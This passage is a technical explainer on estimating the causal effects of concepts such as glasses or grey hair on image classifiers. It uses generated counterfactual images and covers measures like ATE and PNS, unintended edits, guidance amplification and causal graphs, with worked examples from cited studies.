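| 1 | −0.5 → 0.5 | 0.38 → 0.62 | young → old |
| 2 | 5 → 3 | 0.99 → 0.95 | old → old |
| Average effect | −0.5 | +0.10 | +0.5 |

Face 2's logit falls twice as much as face 1's rises, but its probability hardly changes because the classifier was already almost certain. The average changes in logit, probability and decision are all correct. The change in decisions matters most to the people being classified. The change in logits is better for testing whether the classifier uses a concept at all, because logits can still change noticeably when the classifier is almost certain.

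An average treatment effect depends on the set of images used, because it is a weighted mean of the effects in different groups. In the study by Bjøru and colleagues, grey hair flipped far more decisions for men than for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the same classifier would have had an overall flip rate of 38% instead of 31.8%. Zablocki and colleagues tested their age classifier on 200 CelebA faces, chosen so that it labelled half of them "old" and half "young". Their estimates describe that balanced set and might differ for CelebA as a whole.

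The baseline is the value the investigator compares the concept with. For glasses this is usually "no glasses", but for hair colour there are several options. If a face scores 0.10 with brown hair, 0.40 with grey and 0.10 with white, the effect of white hair is zero compared with brown and −0.30 compared with grey. Removing an object also requires a choice, because something has to fill the gap. Zablocki and colleagues filled it with plain background in their CLEVR scenes, and filling it with another object would have measured a different effect.

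### When effects cancel

An average of zero can hide a great deal. Suppose a classifier treats glasses as a sign of age in men and of youth in women. An investigator makes both versions of 100 portraits and counts the decisions, with 1 for "old" and 0 for "young":

| Decision without glasses | Decision with glasses | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

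Glasses flip 60 of the 100 decisions, 30 in each direction, so the average treatment effect on decisions is (30 − 30)/100 = 0. A classifier unaffected by glasses would have the same average.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) keeps the two directions apart. For a class y, it is the probability that an image gets class y with the concept and loses it without the concept. Zablocki and colleagues estimate it from pairs of real and edited images:

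PNS(y) = (1/N) · ( Σ 1[f(x) = y and f(x⁻) ≠ y] + Σ 1[f(x⁺) = y and f(x) ≠ y] ).

The left-hand sum is over the images that contain the concept, and x⁻ is each image with the concept removed. The right-hand sum is over the images that lack the concept, and x⁺ is each image with the concept added. In the example, PNS(1) and PNS(0) are both 0.30.

With two classes, the causal concept effect (CaCE) on decisions follows directly from these figures. The individual effect is +1 for each image that the concept moves into class 1, −1 for each image that it moves out, and 0 for all others. If n₊ images move in and n₋ move out, then

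CaCE = (n₊ − n₋)/N = PNS(1) − PNS(0).

Adding the two instead of subtracting them gives the share of all decisions that flip.

For glasses and the class "old", Zablocki and colleagues report a CaCE of 11.5% and a PNS of 16.0%. The difference, 4.5%, is the PNS for "young". Out of 200 faces, glasses therefore moved 32 towards "old" and 9 towards "young". For a receding hairline, the CaCE was 2.0% and the PNS was 5.0%, so 10 faces moved towards "old" and 6 towards "young".

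The two measures can rank concepts differently. A receding hairline has a lower CaCE than neck wrinkles (2.0% against 3.0%) but a higher PNS (5.0% against 3.5%). Zablocki and colleagues prefer PNS for this classifier. However, PNS cannot be negative, so accidental flips always raise it. If an imprecise edit randomly flips five faces to "old" and five to "young", the CaCE stays at zero but the PNS is 2.5%. Most of the flips for the hairline, 10 in one direction and 6 in the other, may be accidental in this way.

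Zablocki and colleagues also use the gap between PNS(1) and CaCE as a clue. On CLEVR, where they trained each classifier on a known rule, the gap was never more than 0.5 percentage points for the true rule. It was usually just as small for rules that were too narrow, such as "cyan sphere" instead of "cyan object", although "cyan cube" had a gap of 1.0 point. Rules that were too broad often had larger gaps, of up to 2 points. But with about 200 images, a single image accounts for half a percentage point. And for one classifier that had learned "red metal object", the overly broad rule "red object" also had a gap of only 0.5 points.

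### When only the averages are known

Counting flips in each direction requires both versions of the same image. Li and colleagues generated one group of classroom images with the concept and a separate group without it, which gives only an average for each group. Let p₁ be the share of images classified as class 1 in the group with the concept, and p₀ the share in the group without it. These shares determine the difference between PNS(1) and PNS(0), but not the two values themselves.

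They do limit the possible values. Zablocki and colleagues cite a lower bound from the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl: PNS(1) is at least p₁ − p₀. This holds because PNS(1) = (p₁ − p₀) + PNS(0), and PNS(0) cannot be negative. An upper bound follows from the definition. Every image that counts towards PNS(1) is in class 1 with the concept, so PNS(1) cannot exceed p₁. Each of them is also outside class 1 without the concept, so PNS(1) cannot exceed 1 − p₀ either. Together,

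max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS(1) ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

How much this reveals depends on the two shares:

| Class 1 with the concept | Class 1 without it | ATE | PNS(1) | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 10% to 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 90% to 100% |

In the top row, an effect of 0.10 is compatible with almost any amount of flipping. In the middle row, the same effect determines how much flipping occurred, because no image started in class 1 and so none could leave it.

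If the concept never moves an image out of class 1, PNS(0) is zero and PNS(1) equals the ATE. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for a classifier that labels a scene 1 whenever it contains a red object, since adding another red object cannot change that label. It is riskier for glasses, which moved nine faces out of class 1 in the experiment by Zablocki and colleagues. The assumption can be checked with pairs of images, but usually not with separate groups.

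### Concepts that work together

A concept may have no effect on the predicted label on its own but a large effect together with another concept. For example, an age classifier's logit for "old" might start at −3 and rise by 2 for wrinkles and by 2 for grey hair. With a decision threshold of 0, the classifier would predict "old" only when both features are present, because either one alone raises the logit only to −1, while both raise it to 1.

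| Wrinkles | Grey hair | Logit | p(old) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | 0.05 | young |
| yes | no | −1 | 0.27 | young |
| no | yes | −1 | 0.27 | young |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.73 | old |

For a smooth-skinned face with brown hair, adding either concept alone leaves the decision at "young", but adding both changes it. An investigator who tested the concepts one at a time, and only on such faces, would find that neither affects the decision.

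The usual measure of interaction is the output with both concepts, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For decisions, where 1 means "old", this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For probabilities it is 0.24. For logits it is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−3) = 0, because each concept adds 2 whether or not the other is present. Both concepts are needed for the decision "old" only because of where the threshold lies. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore state whether it was measured on decisions, probabilities or logits.

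The interaction also makes the average effect of wrinkles depend on how common grey hair is in the chosen images:

| Share of faces with grey hair | Effect of wrinkles on the logit | On p(old) | On decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The effect on decisions is nine times as large in the bottom row, although the classifier is the same. An investigator can find out whether one concept's effect depends on another by calculating the effect separately for faces with and without grey hair, or by editing two concepts at once, as Zablocki and colleagues did with real classifiers. With ten concepts, there are 45 pairs to test.

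### Necessity and sufficiency apart

PNS still mixes two kinds of evidence: images that lose the class when the concept goes, and images that gain it when the concept arrives. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, score them separately:

- Necessity: of the images that have the concept and are in class 1, the share that leave class 1 when the concept is removed.
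- Sufficiency: of the images that lack the concept and are in class 0, the share that enter class 1 when the concept is added.

Zablocki and colleagues show how the scores combine:

PNS(1) = P(concept present, class 1) · necessity + P(concept absent, class 0) · sufficiency.

Two classifiers can have the same ATE and PNS but opposite scores. This can happen, for example, when half the images contain concept A and concept B is equally common in images with and without A.

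| Rule for class 1 | Images with B | ATE of A | PNS(1) of A | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| A or B | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Under "A and B", an image must have A to be in class 1, but adding A usually doesn't change an image's class because B is missing. Under "A or B", adding A to any image in class 0 moves it to class 1, but removing A rarely changes the class because B is usually there too.

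The distinction helps explain why two studies reported such different figures for glasses. Bjøru and colleagues found that adding glasses changed the classifier's label for only 0.2% of young-looking faces, while Zablocki and colleagues found a PNS of 16.0%. The 0.2% is a sufficiency score, because it covers only faces without glasses that the classifier labelled young. It leaves out older-looking faces that the classifier might label young if their glasses were removed. The studies also used different classifiers and editors, so this may be only part of the explanation.

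Alipour and colleagues calculated their scores for a classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive. They generated 200 faces with StyleGAN2 and trained a small network to increase or decrease a chosen attribute by shifting a face's settings while keeping them close to the original. They tested six attributes in both directions, which gives four scores per attribute. Increasing heavy make-up or youth was most likely to turn "unattractive" into "attractive", and increasing baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse.

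The necessity score for increasing an attribute is easy to misread. It is the share of faces labeled "attractive" that lose the label when the attribute increases, so a high score for baldness means that hair is necessary for the label, not baldness.

Alipour and colleagues checked the method by applying it to a simple classifier with known weights. Attributes with negative weights, such as baldness, had high necessity scores when increased, and attributes with large positive weights, such as youth, had high sufficiency scores. But they acknowledge that they did not properly separate the effects of different attributes, so an edit for one may also have changed others.

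All these scores are shares of particular groups, and the groups can be small. If no image in class 1 contains the concept, necessity can't be estimated. Zablocki and colleagues set the score to zero in that case, which is also the score for a concept that was never necessary. Publishing the size of each group would avoid the ambiguity.

### Changing a concept gradually

Comparing two values of a concept can miss effects at the values between them. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) gives the example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier may shift towards "old" as the hair turns grey, then return to "young" as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would show no effect.

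Their method makes a whole series of edits to one photograph. In two of their four experiments, they used an editor that follows written instructions and raised its guidance scale step by step so that the edit grew stronger. They then ran the classifier on every image and calculated the expected property gradient magnitude:

E[|∇X|] = (1/n) Σ |∇ₓ f(Iₓ)|.

In this formula, n is the number of images in the series, Iₓ is the image at step x, and ∇ₓ f is the rate at which the classifier's output changes at that step. This rate is estimated from the outputs for neighbouring images. A value of 0.01 means a probability changes by about one percentage point per step. Suppose p(old) takes the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 as the hair changes. The first and last values are the same, but the output changes by a total of 0.60 over the five steps, an average of 0.12 per step.

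With only two images, the measure is the absolute value of the individual effect, as an earlier version of the paper from 2025 shows. Its average over many photographs therefore equals the absolute value of the CaCE only if the concept changes every output in the same direction. When the outputs are decisions, the average is PNS(1) + PNS(0), so it would be 0.60 for the 100 portraits with an ATE of zero.

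Random fluctuations also produce a positive value, so Penzel and Denzler add a significance test. They shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times, recalculate the measure each time and check whether the original value is unusual at the 1% level. An unusually low value can also count as evidence, because it can show that the output changes smoothly with the edit. For example, if nine outputs rise evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, neighbours differ by 0.1, but after shuffling they differ by about 0.33 on average.

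A statistically significant effect can still be very small. Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They took a photograph of a light-furred dog and gradually darkened either its fur or the background.

| Classifier | Fur: E[\|∇X\|] | Fur: decision flips? | Background: E[\|∇X\|] | Background: decision flips? |
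|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six results were significant, including an average change of 0.006 percentage points per step. The measure may also reveal little about decisions. In the table, darkening the fur gave almost the same value for all three classifiers, but it flipped the decision only for the two trained on biased data. The averages differed more when Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur in all the test photographs of dark cats. They were 0.0015 for the classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

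They also used the measure to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. It was right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time for the two biased classifiers, while the best of six methods that mark important parts of an image was right 67.7% and 67.1% of the time. This comparison favours their measure, however, because the measure is calculated from the classifier's outputs on the edited images, and those outputs also determine whether the answer changes.

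Edits can also be made without a generator. Coloured patches often appear in photographs of harmless moles, so a classifier may take them as a sign that a mole is harmless. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into ten melanoma photographs, from transparent to opaque. The measure ranged from 0.0021 to 0.0053 for four types of network trained on data with this bias, and was at most 0.0006 for the same types trained without patches. In another test, they photographed toy animals on a turntable and used CLIP to compare the pictures with written descriptions. The match was best from the side and worst from the front and back, so comparing only front with back would have missed most of the effect.

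Effects can also change during training. Penzel and Denzler edited a photograph of a young person to make the hair grey, and tested eight types of network after each of 100 passes through the training data. In one type, DenseNet121, the response to grey hair rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network labelled the unedited photograph correctly every time. An average over many faces might be steadier, but an effect measured on one saved version of a classifier may not hold for the next.

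The method's step size is a weakness because equal steps in the guidance scale don't necessarily darken the fur by equal amounts. According to the 2025 version, the same settings darkened the fur at different points in different photographs, and the classifiers' decisions also flipped at different points. Using twice as many steps over the same range would also roughly halve the measure. Values are therefore comparable only if the edits cover similar changes in a similar number of steps.

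### What to report with an average effect

A report of an average effect should include a confidence interval, the distribution of the individual effects and the flip rate in each direction. Zablocki and colleagues' figures for glasses are enough to calculate all three for the classifier's decisions. Of the 200 faces, 32 have an effect of +1, 9 have an effect of −1 and 159 have an effect of 0, so the mean is 0.115 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The standard error is 0.44/√200 ≈ 0.031, and the 95% interval is about 5 to 18 percentage points. For the receding hairline, the interval is about −2 to +6 percentage points, so those 200 faces do not show whether it makes the classifier more likely to classify a face as "old".

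| | Glasses | Receding hairline |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Decision "old" | Decision "old" |
| Images | 200 CelebA faces, half labelled "old" | The same set |
| Comparison | With and without glasses | With and without a receding hairline |
| ATE (95% interval) | +11.5 points (5 to 18) | +2.0 points (−2 to +6) |
| Flips to "old" | 32 (16.0%) | 10 (5.0%) |
| Flips to "young" | 9 (4.5%) | 6 (3.0%) |
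| No flip | 159 (79.5%) | 184 (92.0%) |

When the outcome is a decision, the last three rows give the complete distribution of individual effects. For probabilities or logits, a histogram would show whether most images respond a little or a few respond strongly. If space is short, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles give a rough idea. Reporting results separately for groups that may respond differently, such as men and women, can reveal effects that cancel in the average. Counting flips for a matched control edit as well would show how many come from the editing itself.

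## What if the generator changes several things at once?

A generator that adds glasses to a face may also turn the hair grey, and the classifier then responds to both changes. Suppose this happens in 30% of images. Glasses raise the age classifier's p(old) by 0.02 and grey hair raises it by 0.40. If the classifier is additive, so that each concept shifts the output by the same amount whatever else the picture contains, an investigator who tests glasses will measure

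0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.14.

That is seven times the true effect, and most of it comes from the hair. The general formula is

measured effect = τ + Σ dⱼ · τⱼ.

Here τ is the true effect of the edited concept, and τⱼ is the effect of another concept j. dⱼ is the share of images in which the edit adds concept j, minus the share in which it removes j. Using more photographs would not remove this error.

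Unintended changes can also hide a real effect. Suppose adding glasses raises p(old) by 0.10, but the generator also removes wrinkles from 25% of the faces it edits, which lowers p(old) by 0.40 for those faces. The measured average effect is 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0, so the investigator wrongly concludes that the classifier ignores glasses.

The bias depends on the classifier as well as the generator. If a generator often darkens the background, this won't affect the test of a classifier that ignores backgrounds, but it could invalidate the test of one that relies on them.

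Real classifiers are rarely additive. The formula still works if τⱼ is the effect of grey hair on faces that already have glasses, averaged over the faces whose hair changed. An investigator who measured this effect only on faces without glasses might get a different figure and misjudge the bias.

The measured effect can also depend on whether the generator adds or removes glasses. If half the people already wore glasses, and removing the glasses doesn't change their hair, the measured effect is 0.02 for them and 0.14 for the others, or 0.08 overall. A large gap between the two groups is therefore a warning sign that the generator is changing something else, although the groups may also differ for other reasons.

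### Correlations in the training data

Generators learn what a concept looks like from examples that usually contain other concepts too. Bjøru and colleagues note that a generator trained only with the label "young" may learn to add grey hair whenever it ages a face. They also gave their generator a label for grey hair, and during training a network checked whether each generated image had the requested age and hair. This pushed the generator to change age and grey hair separately, but the method only helps with labelled concepts.

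*Causal-Adapter* reports that when a basic version of its generator was asked to add beards to women, it also gave them male facial features. If such images were used to test a classifier that labels faces as women or men, they would greatly exaggerate the effect of beards, because the classifier would also be responding to the other changes to the face.

### Attribute amplification

Guidance, the technique that strengthens a generator's response to its instructions, can also cause unintended changes. A conditional generator usually receives a whole list of concept values, such as "old, male, smiling", even if the investigator has changed only one of them. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the response to the entire list. If the investigator changes only the age of a man with a faint smile, he may therefore come out both older and smiling broadly.

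*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) calls this attribute amplification. In one example, changing a man into a woman at a high guidance scale also strengthened the smile. In another, adding a smile made the person look older and added glasses. Glasses were not on the list of concepts, so guidance cannot have strengthened them directly. The glasses may have come with the older face, in which case guidance and a correlation in the training data both contributed.

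Their remedy, FCFG, divides the list into groups and gives each group its own guidance scale:

ε̃(z) = ε(z) + Σ ωₘ · [ε(z, cₘ) − ε(z)].

As before, ε(z) is the noise the network predicts without any condition. In cₘ, every concept outside group m is blank. The scale for group m is ωₘ, and setting it to 1 applies the condition without strengthening it.

Suppose the network predicts 0.3 for a pixel with no condition, 0.5 when given only "old", and 0.4 when given only "male, smiling". With a scale of 2.5 for both groups, the result is 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. With a scale of 2.5 for "old" and 1 for "male, smiling", the result is 0.9. The push towards "old" stays at 0.5, while the push towards "male, smiling" falls from 0.25 to 0.1.

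The formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, so Xia and colleagues advise keeping strongly entangled concepts in one group. FCFG needs no change to a trained generator, as long as each concept occupies its own part of the condition and can be left blank. However, the network was never trained on partly blank conditions. Xia and colleagues noticed no artefacts from this, but warn that problems could appear with many groups or very strong guidance.

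To measure amplification, Xia and colleagues ran separately trained classifiers on the generated images and calculated the AUC for each concept. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image that should show the concept than to a random image that should not. If guidance exaggerates existing smiles, the classifier separates smiling from unsmiling faces more easily and the AUC for smiling rises. They report the change in AUC, in percentage points, relative to a guidance scale of 1.

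In a comparison on smiles in CelebA-HQ, SA-DCG, a diffusion method that uses a single scale, raised the AUC for smiling by 12.9 points, but also raised the AUC for sex by 3.0 points. FCFG raised the AUC for smiling by 13.1 points and lowered the AUC for sex by 1.5 points, so it also had some effect on sex.

The difference was larger on chest X-rays. When the researchers changed the patient's sex, ordinary guidance raised the AUC for concepts that should have stayed the same by 10.7 points. Two older generators based on VAEs raised it by 9.0 and 5.7 points, and FCFG raised it by 0.6. FCFG still raised the AUC for sex by 7.6 points. When they added or removed fluid around the lungs, FCFG raised the AUC for fluid by 18.8 points and the AUC for the other concepts by only 0.6.

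This is good evidence that a single guidance scale causes amplification and that separate scales reduce it. But comparing with a scale of 1 misses any unintended change already present at that scale, such as a face becoming male when a beard is added. Xia and colleagues also measured how clearly the images showed each concept, not how a target classifier's average treatment effect (ATE) changed. The benefit of separate scales for an ATE would depend on how strongly the classifier responds to the amplified concepts.

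If an investigator must use ordinary guidance, generating both versions of each face at the same guidance scale should largely cancel out any exaggerated smile.

### Total and direct effects

Some additional changes belong in the picture. Ageing really does turn hair grey, so a counterfactual image of someone forty years older may be wrong if the hair stays brown. Whether it is wrong depends on which of two effects the investigator wants to measure. With A for age and H for hair colour, they are

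total effect = E[f(I) | do(A = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(A = 0)],

direct effect = E[f(I) | do(A = 1, H = h)] − E[f(I) | do(A = 0, H = h)],

where h is the hair colour each person already has. The total effect lets the hair change as a consequence of age, and the direct effect keeps it fixed.

Suppose wrinkles and other signs of age raise p(old) by 0.30, and ageing also turns the hair grey in 30% of people, which raises p(old) by another 0.40 for each of them. The direct effect of ageing is then 0.30, and the total effect is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.42. The extra 0.12 is calculated the same way as the error in the glasses example, but it belongs in the total effect because ageing turns hair grey and glasses do not. It would be an error only in an estimate of the direct effect.

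The total effect shows, for example, how a classifier would treat the same customers when they are older. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier responds to signs of age other than grey hair needs the direct effect. What counts as "direct" depends on which concepts are held fixed. In this example, grey hair is held fixed, but wrinkles still count as part of ageing.

Bjøru and colleagues calculated both kinds of figure, though without using these terms, for a classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive. They considered young women without make-up whom the classifier had labelled unattractive. In their causal model, make-up affects how pointed the nose looks and how arched the eyebrows are. Adding make-up changed the label with a probability of 0.410 when these features could change in response, and 0.353 when they were held fixed. The difference was much smaller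 for the age classifier, where making young faces old changed the label with a probability of 0.972 when hair and glasses could change in response, and 0.966 when they could not.

### Generating images from a causal graph

Estimating a total effect requires specifying which other concepts should change when the generator edits one. A causal graph shows this with arrows, for example from age to grey hair. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) train a small neural network for each concept in the graph. Each network takes the values of the concept's direct causes and predicts the probability of each value of the concept.

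For a given photograph, Parafita and Vitrià apply the intervention to this model and draw several sets of concept values from it. They then generate an image for each set, run the classifier on all the images and average the results. The generator also receives the original photograph, so that the person stays the same.

They also object to treating images found by searching for a flip as evidence of causes. Such a search may change a feature only because the change makes the real cause more likely. For instance, if the classifier responds to beards, the search might make a face more masculine while adding a beard, and an investigator could mistake the facial shape for the cause.

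Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built a complete system of this kind, called ImageCFGen. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder E infers a code z from the photograph x and its concept values a. The code should contain everything the concepts leave out, such as the pose and the background.
2. The investigator sets the chosen concept to a new value.
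3. The causal model updates the consequences of that concept, which gives a new list of values a′.
4. A generator G makes the counterfactual image G(z, a′).

The encoder and generator are parts of a GAN. Dash and colleagues compare the counterfactual image with G(z, a), the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, rather than with the photograph itself.

Step 3 must account for what the photograph already shows. Suppose 2% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and each person has a fixed tendency u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A young person is grey if u is below 0.02, and an old person if u is below 0.40. A young person who is not grey must have a u of at least 0.02, so the chance that they would be grey when old is (0.40 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 39%. A young person who is already grey would certainly be grey when old. A model that ignored the photograph and sampled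 the hair colour again would give both people a 40% chance, and would remove grey hair from 60% of those who already had it.

When several images are possible, the classifier's answer for each must be weighted by that image's probability. In one example from Bjøru and colleagues, the classifier labelled a young woman's aged face old only if it had grey hair, glasses or both. Their causal model gave the image with neither a weight of 0.879. The other three images consistent with do(Young = 0) had a combined weight of 0.121, which is the probability that ageing her would change the decision. When they resampled her hair colour and glasses instead of using what the photograph showed, the probability was 0.137.

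ImageCFGen's most convincing results were on handwritten digits, where the correct graph was known. Thicker strokes are also brighter in this dataset, but which digit is drawn affects neither thickness nor brightness. When Dash and colleagues changed the digit, thickness and brightness stayed the same, and when they increased the thickness, the brightness changed with it. Their median error after setting a stroke thickness was 0.408, higher than the 0.253 of an earlier method based on VAEs, but their error for brightness was lower, at 10.7 compared with 12.5.

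They tested an attractiveness classifier on CelebA. Their bias score is the share of decisions that flip to "attractive" minus the share that flip away from it, which is the ATE on decisions.

| Edit | Decisions that flip | ATE on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
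| Brighter photograph | 19.2% | −0.001 |

Adding pale skin greatly increased the ATE for both hair colours. A generator that makes skin paler could also brighten the whole picture, so the last row serves as a control. Brightening flipped even more decisions, but about equally often in each direction. General brightness is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of pale skin, though other unintended changes might. We also can't learn much from these figures about the value of the causal graph, because the graph for this experiment had no arrows between the edited concepts.

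### The graph is an assumption

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that ImageCFGen relies on accurate knowledge of the causal graph. Data alone is often not enough to determine that graph. If two concepts tend to occur together, the data may be equally consistent with the first causing the second, the second causing the first, or a common cause of both.

Bjøru and colleagues built their graph using statistical tests and a language model, which they used to set the directions of the arrows. They required age and gender to be independent because they attributed the correlation between the two in CelebA to how the photographs had been collected. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, reasoning that social expectations might affect who smiles. These choices are reasonable, but another researcher could make different ones. Dash and colleagues did not edit gender in their main experiment because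 they saw no way to draw a graph for it that was free of social bias.

A wrong arrow can make a biased estimate look correct. If someone draws an arrow from glasses to grey hair, the generator will add grey hair to some faces by design. The investigator will then report 0.14 as the total effect of glasses, and a check for unintended changes will not detect the error.

Even if the graph's arrows are right, the data do not determine the exact equations. For the young woman, Bjøru and colleagues calculated the result for every set of equations that fits their graph and the data, and got a range of 0.121 to 0.138. The range is narrow, but it depends on the graph being correct. Repeating the calculation with several plausible graphs would show how much the result changes with the graph.

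*Causal-Adapter* includes a test of what happens when the graph is wrong. It uses computer-generated images of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow, for which the laws of physics determine the correct graph. The researchers moved the light and measured the average error in each property of the resulting images:

| Property | No graph | Graph with a wrong arrow | Correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
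| Light position | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Pendulum angle | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Shadow length | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.051 |
| Shadow position | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

When the generator had no causal graph, moving the light also moved the pendulum. Using a graph with one wrong arrow doubled the error in the shadow's length but didn't affect the error in its position. Even this faulty graph was much better than none here, though a graph with more mistakes might not be. Nobody has a correct graph for faces to compare with.

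The generator may not follow the graph even if the graph is correct. For example, it may add some grey when given the instruction "old, brown hair". Bjøru and colleagues checked for such mistakes only by looking at generated images.

### Comparing edited concepts with changed concepts

A more systematic check is to edit one concept at a time and measure all the others. The results form a matrix, like this invented example. Each column is an edit, and each entry is the share of images that gained the row's concept minus the share that lost it.

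| Concept that changed | Edit: add glasses | Edit: add grey hair | Edit: add wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Grey hair | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Wrinkles | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A perfect editor would have 1.00 on the diagonal and zero everywhere else, unless the investigator wanted total effects. The off-diagonal entries in a column are the dⱼ from the bias formula, and their importance depends on the classifier. If wrinkles had an effect of 0.40, an entry of 0.05 for wrinkles in the first column would add 0.02 to the measured effect of glasses, which is as much as the true effect.

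*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a matrix of this kind for a system called ZOOM. To edit a concept, ZOOM compares CLIP's codes for two phrases, such as "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face", and translates the difference into settings of a StyleGAN generator. It then searches for the edit strength that most changes the target classifier's output. To build the matrix, the researchers did this for 1,000 images, one concept at a time, and recorded the average change in CLIP's score for every concept. The edited concept usually changed the most, which they take as a sign that the edits separate the concepts reasonably well.

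The test by Luo and colleagues assumes that CLIP is unbiased. If CLIP tends to associate glasses with age, the matrix will show a change in age even when the edit changes only the glasses. CLIP also helped to choose the edits, so the test may miss unintended changes that CLIP does not distinguish from the intended one. Judging the images with a separately trained model, known as a pseudo-oracle, would make the test more independent.

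Another of their experiments shows how an imperfect editor can distort the results. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without bangs and only 100 people for each of the other two combinations. They tested it with ZOOM and AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled attributes. In both tests, the classifier was most sensitive to bangs, as intended. But its measured sensitivity to the other attributes was higher with ZOOM than with AttGAN. Luo and colleagues suggest that AttGAN separates attributes better. If so, some of the additional sensitivity measured with ZOOM came from unintended changes to the images and not from the classifier.

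### Confining the edit to one region

If the generator can only change the area around the eyes, adding glasses cannot turn the hair grey. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use this approach in a search for a flip. Their system works on a compressed code of the photograph, which is fast, but decoding the code slightly alters the whole picture. CLEAR therefore adds several safeguards:

- At each step, a Grad-CAM heat map of the target classifier selects the region to edit. The region starts from the top 5% of pixels for smiles and 12% for age.
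- The classifier's gradient changes the code only in that region.
- If the gradient opposes the direction in which the generator is already moving the image, CLEAR weakens the opposing part.
- At the end, CLEAR copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the final region.

On CelebA-HQ, CLEAR's edits for smiles changed an average of 1.30 non-target attributes, compared with 1.41 for MaskDiME. Its edits for age changed an average of 1.38, compared with 1.82 for MaskDiME and 0.84 for the method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*.

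Zeng and colleagues also removed the safeguards one at a time. The table gives the results for smiles.

| Version | Average squared pixel change outside the region | Non-target attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete CLEAR | 0 | 1.30 |
| Original pixels not copied back | 0.011 | 1.61 |
| Opposing part of the gradient kept in full | 0 | 2.16 |
| Classifier sees the whole generated image during the search | 0 | 3.07 |

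The zeros follow automatically from copying the original pixels, as Zeng and colleagues point out, and do not show that CLEAR chose the right region. The last two rows show that an edit can leave everything outside its region unchanged and still change two or three other attributes inside it. With glasses, these are probably the eyebrows, make-up and skin around the eyes. A visible seam at the region's border could also cause errors, because a classifier might respond to it.

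CLEAR searches for edits that flip the classifier's decision, so it does not estimate the average effect of glasses. To estimate that effect, the investigator would have to choose the region to edit from the position of the glasses, without using the classifier. Localised edits are also poorly suited to estimating total effects. For example, an edit limited to the eyes would prevent ageing from changing the hair, even though ageing really does change it.

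### Separating concepts inside the generator

*Causal-Adapter* is designed to keep concepts separate within a text-to-image model. Each concept has its own learned "word", whose code changes with the concept's value. A training penalty keeps each concept's codes similar across images and distinct from those of other concepts. A causal model updates the other concepts that an edit affects. With these additions, giving a woman a beard produced a woman with a beard instead of a male face. This is the correct counterfactual under the causal graph, in which gender affects beards but not the reverse.

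The measurements on CelebA are less impressive than this example. The researchers checked whether the other concepts stayed the same using a score called counterfactual latent divergence, where lower is better. *Causal-Adapter* scored 0.310, slightly worse than the three older generators, which scored between 0.299 and 0.305. The penalty did help, lowering the score from 0.317 to 0.310 on a separate set of CelebA images. The images were far more realistic than those from the older generators, but realistic images can still contain unintended changes.

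An optional setting limits each edit to the parts of the image that the generator associates with the edited word. This improved the score to 0.301 but made some edits less successful. For baldness, a measure of how often a separate classifier recognised the intended result fell from 58.8 to 51.4 out of 100. A test with this setting might therefore underestimate the effect of baldness, because fewer images would show it clearly.

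The results were better for brain scans, where *Causal-Adapter* scored 0.346, about the same as the best older generator, and 0.332 with the localised setting. Neither set of results includes a comparison with a ground-truth effect on a target classifier, so it is unclear how much either version would reduce the bias in an ATE.

### Subtracting the unintended changes

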